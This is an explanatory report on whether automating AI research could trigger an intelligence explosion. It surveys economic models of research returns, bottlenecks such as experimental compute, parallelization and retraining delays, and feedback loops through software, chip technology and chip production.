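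The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, β is 0.72 and the difference shrinks to 0.28. A tenfold increase in pace then takes about 23 months. The table also includes a case in which researchers work much less well in parallel. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every case.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Improvement in software before the pace is tenfold | Months until the pace is tenfold |
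|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | about 370-fold | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | about 4,000-fold | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | about 15 million-fold | 44 |

How much software has to improve matters because r cannot stay above 1 for ever. There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software. Nobody knows where that limit is, but Eth and Davidson make a rough comparison with the human brain. They estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10^26. Matching the brain would therefore have required a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, and the gap widens as training runs grow. The limit could be well beyond that, since the brain may be far from the best possible design, but a 15 million-fold improvement is still much more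 likely to reach it than a 370-fold one.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponents, because every later doubling scales with it. The 4.5-month figure reflects the recent pace of research, when people still did much of the work. Eth and Davidson suggest that millions of automated researchers might cut the first doubling to about a month. With that first doubling and the exponents from the 17-month example, the pace would increase another tenfold in less than four months.

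Progress could still be fast for a while even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and r was 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year, which they consider roughly comparable to the annual gains AI developers were getting from software and hardware together.

### Why the true value of r could be lower or higher

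All these estimates draw on years in which AI companies were adding compute quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs, so its invention would have led to much less progress without growing compute. Each increase in training scale may also have opened up new easy problems that nobody could have worked on before. With a fixed stock of chips, r would probably be lower than the historical figures.

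There are also reasons to think r is higher. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They leave out later training and the tools and instructions that developers build around a finished model. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single such technique often improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. They also cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that these techniques together were worth a threefold increase in compute each year, about as much as better training algorithms. Counting both kinds of improvement would roughly double r, if the research effort behind them grew at the same rate.

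Gains in ability are harder to account for. Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, so making models smarter could add more to research than the equation allows. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r if intelligence is the right thing to measure.

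Using paper counts to measure research effort can bias the estimate of r in either direction. Language models rely on residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. Counting every vision paper as well would include a lot of irrelevant work. The direction of the error in r depends on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the research counted.

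The equation may also fail at such high speeds. Economists have tested it against growth of a few per cent a year, but full automation could multiply research labour many times over within a few years. The equation also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, work that has to happen in sequence, tasks that AI cannot yet do and the time needed to train each new model, any of which could slow or stop the loop.

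## What could hold back automated AI research?

Even if r is above 1, the limits that the research equation leaves out could stall an automated workforce. Researchers have modelled all of these limits since 2025, but the models are based on limited measurements, and for one limit there are none.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The research equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, an assumption Tadepalli also finds implausible. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and a million more copies might fail them too.

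Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. If a model that already writes code starts writing better code, efficiency rises. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a new task. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

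Suppose efficiency improves but capability does not. AI soon finishes its share of the work almost instantly, and the people doing the remaining tasks set the pace. (Economists call this the Baumol effect.) Even with unlimited automated labour, total research effort cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another, with zero meaning not at all. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, automating half the tasks can multiply research effort by at most 6, and automating 90% of them by at most about 370. These gains are large but happen only once. If α stops rising, research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

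If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000 could never do more research than 10,000 people, even if AI mastered every task. Better efficiency would let the same chips do the work of more researchers. Without it, the research workforce would stay the same size while the problems got harder.

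An explosion in this model therefore requires two conditions:

- efficiency returns: λη / β > 1
- capability returns: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

As before, λ describes how well researchers work in parallel and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ% (mu). The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates, so the larger one cannot make up for it if it is too low.

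Each of these returns is the ratio of a rate of progress to the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 1.07 times the second.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. AI can take over more of the work as it completes longer tasks. Human completion times on METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and leaves out the rest, which came from more compute.

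| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Efficiency and capability returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of them. That figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. They alone prevented an explosion in 37% of simulations, compared with only 7% for capability returns alone.

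The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, but 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest did.

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ by a factor of more than ten. Prices of open models suggest that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test has fallen 3.2-fold a year. Researchers who retrained old model designs found that improvements that work equally well at any scale raised efficiency only about 2.6-fold in total from 2012 to 2023. The first estimate alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.4, and the second at about 0.1. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 comes from a weighted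 average of these and two other estimates, so it depends heavily on the weights.

The 60% figure in the capability estimate is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, whereas research projects can last months. If the calculation includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. Capability returns would then be about 1.4, much closer to the threshold but still above it.

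In the model, some tasks always require humans, so automation is never complete. The model also barely accounts for AI becoming better than any human at choosing research directions, which it counts only as greater efficiency. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, likewise find that bottleneck tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. But as Chan and colleagues point out, nobody has data on which research tasks will be the last to be automated.

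### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes compute for running the automated researchers but none for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study whether more thought could replace some of those experiments. A larger workforce could design tests more carefully and discard bad ideas before using any compute to test them. But many ideas that seem promising fail, so they eventually have to be tested.

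Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If salaries double relative to the price of compute, a company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher when the elasticity is 0, doubles it when the elasticity is 1, and quadruples it when the elasticity is 2.

The elasticity also determines how much a sudden, large increase in researchers adds to research effort when the supply of chips is fixed. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights on labour and compute and research effort starting at 1.

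| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, research effort soon reaches a ceiling and adding researchers barely helps. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can keep replacing compute, and whether progress accelerates again depends on whether r is above 1.

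No company has had millions of automated researchers, so Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute spent on research.

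Two analyses of the data gave opposite answers. The baseline analysis counts raw compute. The price of compute fell sharply relative to salaries, and companies used much more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

The alternative analysis counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company's research compute and the compute needed to train its largest models both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they could not use labour instead. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, a value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. More efficient algorithms do not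 help here, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion.

The data cannot show which analysis is right. Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

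How much a shortage of compute would slow automated AI research depends largely on how big experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But this is a one-time gain. If the largest models keep growing, researchers will have to learn from ever smaller fractions of their size to run as many experiments with the same compute. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models and that further research could improve the methods. But small experiments may mislead researchers. One could have undervalued the transformer, for example.

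AI might also get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, known as research taste. It expresses a model's taste as a compute multiplier, which is roughly how much extra experimental compute would bring the same benefit as the model's better choices. The multiplier doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability.

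This rate affects the forecasts of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. In one earlier version, taste doubled about every 8 points, and in 51% of runs better taste alone was enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With the new estimate of 4.6 points, the share rose to 88%. *TasteVal* therefore offers the most direct response to the concern that a shortage of experimental compute could hold back automated research. However, the 88% figure assumes that the trend continues throughout the forecast and that the parts of research taste the test doesn't measure behave as expected.

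Training data is a related limit. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because AI that surpasses people would have to create its own, better training material.

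### How many researchers can work at once?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that doubling the number of researchers cannot always speed up progress by the same factor. In the standard equation it does, whether the workforce grows from 10 people to 20 or from 10 million to 20 million. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

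Trammell proposes that research effort depends on whichever is smaller, the number of researchers available or the number that current tools can put to good use. If a company had 20 million automated researchers but could coordinate only 100,000, the other 19.9 million would add nothing. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that raises this limit. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work together on a project. Another would be a simulator that lets engineers test several changes to a factory at once.

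Automated AI research could be held back partly because some work has to happen in order. Each step of a training run depends on the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily make any single run finish sooner. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) has at least 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, so trying them all instead of training step by step is infeasible.

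Coordination could also hold back automated research. A million researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine their results. AI systems have a big advantage, because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records. Trammell thinks the switch from human to automated research could, in one jump, greatly raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work together. But a 100-fold increase in that limit would accommodate fewer than seven doublings of the workforce.

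Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Today's AI systems vary much less than a human team of the same size, although developers may eventually be able to train more varied ones.

What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, all assuming that software would improve fast enough for an explosion without the ceiling.

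| How fast the ceiling rises | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the automated workforce | An explosion, as in the standard equation |
| More slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself | An explosion, but a slower one |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

Past data cannot show which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint. If so, the ceiling would have had little effect on past data. The estimates of r come from that data, so they could be accurate for the past and still be wrong for a workforce thousands of times larger.

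Trammell instead proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents get the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. At some group size, extra agents would mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves, which would distinguish the three cases. The time limit is important because progress in a longer test would slow anyway as the easy improvements ran out.

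This test would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and it would measure the ceiling, which is currently a guess. A small problem with a numerical score is probably easier to divide up than research on the largest models, so the test might overestimate the ceiling. The ceiling also limits only the benefit of having more researchers. Smarter AI systems could still speed up research after additional copies had stopped helping.

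### How long does one round of improvement take?

Even a perfectly coordinated workforce needs time to turn one AI system into a better one. Ord calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round improves performance. A one-year round that doubles performance and a two-year round that quadruples it have the same doubling time, but the second has twice the generation time.

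Models of an intelligence explosion usually ignore generation time and treat improvement as continuous. They often reduce to the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level of AI and k is a constant. (Ord calls the exponent r, but here it is p, because r already stands for the returns to research effort.) In terms of the research equation, p = 1 + λ − β, so p is above 1 exactly when r is. If λ is 1 and β is 0.72, for example, r is 1.39 and p is 1.28. Whenever p is above 1, this equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

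Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If dA/dt equals A log A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but does not become infinite in finite time. This kind of growth is a rare intermediate case in continuous models, but it is the normal outcome when improvement comes in separate rounds.

The table compares two imaginary AI systems. The first squares its capability score every round, and all its rounds take the same amount of time. The second gains only one point per round, but each round takes half as long as the one before.

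| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rounds: month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Fixed rounds: score | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Shrinking rounds: month | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Shrinking rounds: score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The first system soon has an enormous score, but the score is finite on every date because only finitely many rounds have finished. The second system still looks weak at month 11, but its rounds take 12 months in total, so infinitely many of them finish before month 12 and its score passes every finite number.

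Ord proves that a singularity requires both that capability grow without limit and that the lengths of all the generations add up to a finite total. However large the gain from each generation, the generations must shorten quickly enough to keep that total finite. If they last 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on, with each length equal to 6 months divided by the generation's number, the lengths approach zero but their total still grows without limit.

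Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but those account for only a small part of its research ability, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the underlying model stayed the same.

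A minimum generation time would still allow enormous acceleration. If each generation improves AI by 50%, six-month generations would improve it 2.25-fold in a year. If automation cut the generation time to one month, the yearly improvement would be about 130-fold. Growth would be faster than exponential while generations were getting shorter, then exponential at a much steeper rate, and would finally level off as AI approached some other limit. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without a singularity, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

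This also makes early evidence hard to interpret. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but that would not imply a singularity. It would be more informative to know how long each round takes and how much further developers could shorten it.

### Training runs and ways around them

Training a new model from scratch, which can take three months or more, is probably the most important fixed delay in improving AI software. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author describes as a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow an intelligence explosion.

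The note starts from a rough estimate that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. (Acceleration is faster in the 17-month example, where this takes about 2.6 doublings.) To double the pace of the whole loop, a company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time rather than a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

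Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one software doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, two would be needed when training also has to be shortened.

Forethought also built a simple simulation in which the delay is much longer. It assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but that training runs still take as long as they did before. The table shows how many months pass before the formula reaches infinity.

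| Software doublings needed to double the pace | 4.3 | 3 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First software doubling, in months | 1.4 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Months to infinity, no retraining | 8 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Months to infinity, first run takes 30 days | 16 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Months to infinity, first run takes 100 days | 27 | 16 | 4.6 |

Real capability will not become infinite, so the ratios between the rows are more useful than the dates. With 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long. The 20% estimate is much lower because it assumes companies have already been shortening their runs as research gradually sped up. The more suddenly full automation arrives, the more retraining would slow the progress that follows.

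Companies can also improve a model without starting again, by training it further, building better tools around it or finding ways to run it with less compute. Eth and Davidson think these workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop despite the length of training runs. Chan and colleagues agree that the workarounds exist but say it is unclear how much they can achieve. If Ord is right that improvements around a fixed model soon run out, companies would still need new training runs from time to time.

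Developers can also shorten those runs only to a limited extent. Adding chips helps only while developers can divide each training step among them, and the steps must still run in sequence. A company could train a smaller model in less time, but each round would probably bring a smaller improvement.

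## How would faster AI research spread to chips and to other fields of research?

Better hardware would ease several limits on automated AI research. More chips would allow more experiments and more copies of each automated researcher, and faster chips would shorten training runs. AI could also help design and build those chips. Progress might then accelerate through a larger feedback loop that includes hardware, other sciences and research funding, even if the feedback loop in software is too weak to accelerate alone.

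### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill divide this larger process into three loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI does all of an AI company's research. In the chip technology loop, AI also does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print their circuits). Existing factories can then produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the materials.

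The table's last column shows how far each loop could raise effective compute (the amount of hardware multiplied by software efficiency) before it reached physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print a stock of new chips | About 65% | A million-fold |
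| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can generate the training data for software research themselves and study their own staff at work. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in companies that do not build AI, the tasks are more varied, and many experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved relatively slowly.

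The delays also vary within each loop. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away, but a better ASML machine has to be built and installed before the factory can use it, and a discovery in materials science can take far longer to reach a chip. Companies in a hurry would start with the quickest improvements and move on to slower ones as those ran out. They would also use AI to shorten the remaining delays.

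The earlier loops keep running when later ones begin, so there are three types of explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. Each type would involve more companies and countries than the one before and would probably start less suddenly. Even if AI mastered software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could repeat several times before the first new chips arrived.

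### How likely is each loop to accelerate?

The percentages in the table are judgements, not the output of a model. They leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, explains the reasoning by comparing the returns to research effort, r, across the three loops. For software, r is close to 1, so the odds of acceleration are about even.

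For chip technology, the note starts from a historical r of about 5. That figure counts all the inputs to hardware research, including equipment. If human thought makes up 60% of them, automating only the thinking gives an r of about 3. Better chips let companies train smarter models as well as run more copies of existing ones, which might double r to 6. The note then lowers r to about 4 because the easy improvements are running out, and somewhat further because of warnings that today's chip technology is approaching its limits.

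The doubling for smarter models is the least certain step. Without it, the result is about 2, which is still above the threshold. A 65% chance is therefore cautious given these numbers, and suggests that Forethought does not trust them much.

The case for chip production is simpler. Trammell observes that a society that doubles everything it uses to make goods can always do the same things twice and get at least twice as many goods. Twice as many robots and factories could build twice as many robots and factories, which puts r at 1, and any improvement in the robots would raise r. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but innovation has historically more than made up for the scarcity.

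Forethought adds the r values of loops that run at the same time, so two loops can accelerate together even if neither could alone. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops and 90% for all three. If the individual chances were independent, the probability that at least one loop was strong enough to accelerate alone would be 82.5% for two loops and 96.5% for three, even before counting joint acceleration. Forethought's lower figures make sense because the same problem can weaken all three loops, for instance if more intelligence does little to speed up research.

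Depending on which loops are strong enough, the transition could take quite different courses. Forethought considers three of them fairly plausible:

- **Rapid:** software improves at least a million-fold within months. The resulting technology shortens the delays in the chip loops, which take over before progress noticeably slows.
- **Bumpy:** software improves quickly but slows down after about a thousand-fold gain. AI progress then waits for better chips and more factories, and eventually becomes extremely fast.
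- **Gradual:** software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate by themselves. A full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as industry expands.

The bumpy and gradual courses have received much less attention. In both, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after a long industrial build-up.

### When research sectors feed one another

The three loops leave out the rest of science and the economy. Davidson and colleagues include both in their model of explosive growth, which treats research as a network of sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips speed up software research, for example, and better software can help design chips. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

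OpenAI (2026) describes a similar loop in its own business. More efficient infrastructure lets it train and run better models, better models bring in more customers, and their payments fund the next generation of infrastructure.

With the model's estimates filled in, growth becomes explosive if

fY + 1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA > 1

Each f is the share of tasks in one area that machines do instead of people. fY is for producing final output, meaning the economy's goods and services. fS is for software research, fH is for hardware research, and fA is for general research, which covers technology for the rest of the economy.

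To see why the terms add up, suppose that machines and AI can do 10% more work. If they do a share f of a sector's tasks, its total effort rises by about f × 10%. The number in front of f converts this effort into progress. It is 5 for hardware research, so 1% more effort eventually makes hardware 5% better. Better technology then increases the work that AI can do, and higher output pays for more machines. Each round of growth is larger than the last if these gains total more than the original 10%, and smaller if they total less.

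The table works through three cases.

| Case | Final output | Software research | Hardware research | General research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% of tasks automated everywhere | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 17% in software and hardware research, none elsewhere | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.02 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 1.33 |

In the first case, AI does only about one task in eight, yet the economy is on the edge of explosive growth. Hardware research accounts for two-thirds of the total. The second case requires no automation outside the two kinds of computing research, and hardware research again accounts for most of the total.

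The third case is the closest to a software-driven explosion. Fully automating software research gives exactly 1, the borderline between steady and accelerating growth, so a little automation elsewhere (here, one in twenty of the tasks in other sectors) is enough to make growth accelerate. When Davidson and colleagues simulate this case using trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

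### Why hardware research counts for so much

The weight of 5 on hardware research comes from the history of computer chips. Chips have improved enormously since the early 1970s, although doubling their density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

An earlier version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, from 2017, separates the two effects. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, while research productivity, the progress produced by a given amount of research, fell by about 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, so β was above 3. Chip research became much less productive mainly because companies put so much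 effort into it.

| Field | β | Doublings of the technology when research effort doubles (1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of US listed companies, over three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Bloom and colleagues do not estimate β for medicine, because the result would depend on the units they used to measure health. The published version of their paper lowers β for the whole economy to 3.1, the value Davidson and colleagues use. The model's weight for general research is 0.53, somewhat higher than the reciprocal of 3.1 (0.32) but still only about a tenth of the weight for hardware.

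These differences are a reason to expect uneven progress even if AI were equally good at every kind of research. Doubling research effort would have made chips 32 times as dense but raised corn yields by only 10% to 17%.

Chips may not keep responding so strongly. The data end in 2014 and measure how many components fit on a chip, not how much AI work a dollar buys. Forethought thinks that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current approach. Going much further would take new kinds of hardware, and past trends may not predict progress on those.

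### A large effect can still be slow

A weight of 5 describes the eventual effect of more research, which may take decades to appear. The next table uses the research equation to show how far ahead of its previous path each technology would be if research effort doubled permanently. It assumes that researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). Software starts out doubling every 4.5 months, with a β of 0.72. Chips and the whole economy start from the growth rates and β values that Bloom and colleagues estimated.

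| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2.2 times | 2.6 times | 2.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Chips | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 7.7 times | 32 times |
| Whole economy | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

Doubling effort doubles the pace of progress in every field at first. In software, problems soon get harder, and most of the extra speed is gone within two years. In chips, problems get harder so gradually that the extra speed lasts for decades. Software is still ahead after three years, even though it eventually gains much less.

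Manufacturing adds a delay that these figures don't include. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay, which resembles Ord's generation time, separately from the strength of the loop. Suppose two loops each improve AI by 20% per round, but a round takes three months in the first and two years in the second. After four years, the first has improved AI about 18-fold and the second by 44%. The paper also allows for part of each gain to be lost during development, for example if a better design has to wait for factory space.

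Hardware research could therefore have the greatest leverage in the model but still contribute to acceleration late and slowly. The model's condition can be used to work out whether growth will eventually explode once AI does a given share of the work, but not when AI will reach that share.

### What AI contributes to chip design now

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an early example of the chip technology loop. OpenAI designed it with the chip company Broadcom to run finished models. OpenAI says the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models sped up parts of the work. Going from concept to tape-out usually takes two to three years, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

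That comparison overstates the speed-up. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from when the first team members were hired in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. This is still very fast, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and an exceptionally strong team. The most specific evidence of AI's contribution is OpenAI's report that AI reduced the area of two kinds of computing block by 8% and 10%. These savings are useful, but much smaller than the gains from one generation to the next that drive chip progress.

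The delay after tape-out was longer than the design work. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect production to increase during 2027, with most of the output towards the end of the year. That is almost three and a half years after the first hires. If AI had cut the 16 months before tape-out to one month, the whole process would still have taken more than two years. And because Jalapeño cannot train new models, OpenAI would still need other companies' chips for training.

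Software for the Jalapeño chip improved within days, while other work on the same project took years. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote much of the low-level code that runs AI models on the chip. In less than two weeks, the chip's output more than doubled at some settings.

AI agents cannot yet reliably design chips on their own. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog design tasks. The agents had to turn a written specification into a physical layout. Independent programs then tested whether each circuit worked and could be manufactured, and checked properties such as timing and power use. Across 396 attempts, 25% of digital designs and 35.2% of analog designs met the requirements.

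The successful agents often improved their designs substantially. The others had trouble with how a change at one stage affects the next, lost good designs while looking for better ones, or failed to repair faults they had already diagnosed. Wong's pass rates suggest that people will have to check and correct AI designs for the time being. They do not measure the share of hardware research that AI can do, since the benchmark leaves out manufacturing research and all other laboratory work.

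Synopsys, a large supplier of chip design software, has built seven specialised agents that work alongside its customers' own AI systems. It plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). If such tools spread, they will speed up design work at many chip companies, not just at AI developers that make their own chips.

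### How robust are the thresholds?

The weights in the growth model are uncertain. The model gives software a weight of 1. The central estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* were all higher, but the plausible range extends well below 1. The weight for hardware may need to be about 3 instead of 5 if AI can automate only the thinking part of hardware research. The table shows the model's results with lower weights.

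| Weights | Automation needed in every sector | Automation needed if only software and hardware research are automated | Total with all software research and 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software 1, hardware 5 (the model's values) | 13% | 17% | 1.33 |
| Software 0.5, hardware 5 | 14% | 18% | 0.83 |
| Software 1, hardware 3 | 18% | 25% | 1.23 |
| Software 0.5, hardware 3 | 20% | 29% | 0.73 |

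The first two thresholds depend mainly on hardware and hardly change when the software weight is halved. The third case is more sensitive and does not explode if the software weight is below about 0.67, a value well within the plausible range. With a software weight of 0.5 and full automation of software research, automating 8% of the work elsewhere instead of 5% would be enough for an explosion.

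The six-year figure is less reliable than the thresholds because the investment rate affects how soon the explosion comes, and the simulation uses unrealistic investment rates. The investment rate doesn't affect the thresholds, since a country that always spends 2% of its output on research increases its research budget at the same rate as one that always spends 4%. The six-year figure is therefore an illustration of how quickly the loops could combine rather than a forecast.

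Forethought's judgements offer little independent support for the model. Tom Davidson worked on both, and Forethought's note draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the model's other authors. Both also rely on similar evidence about past hardware progress.

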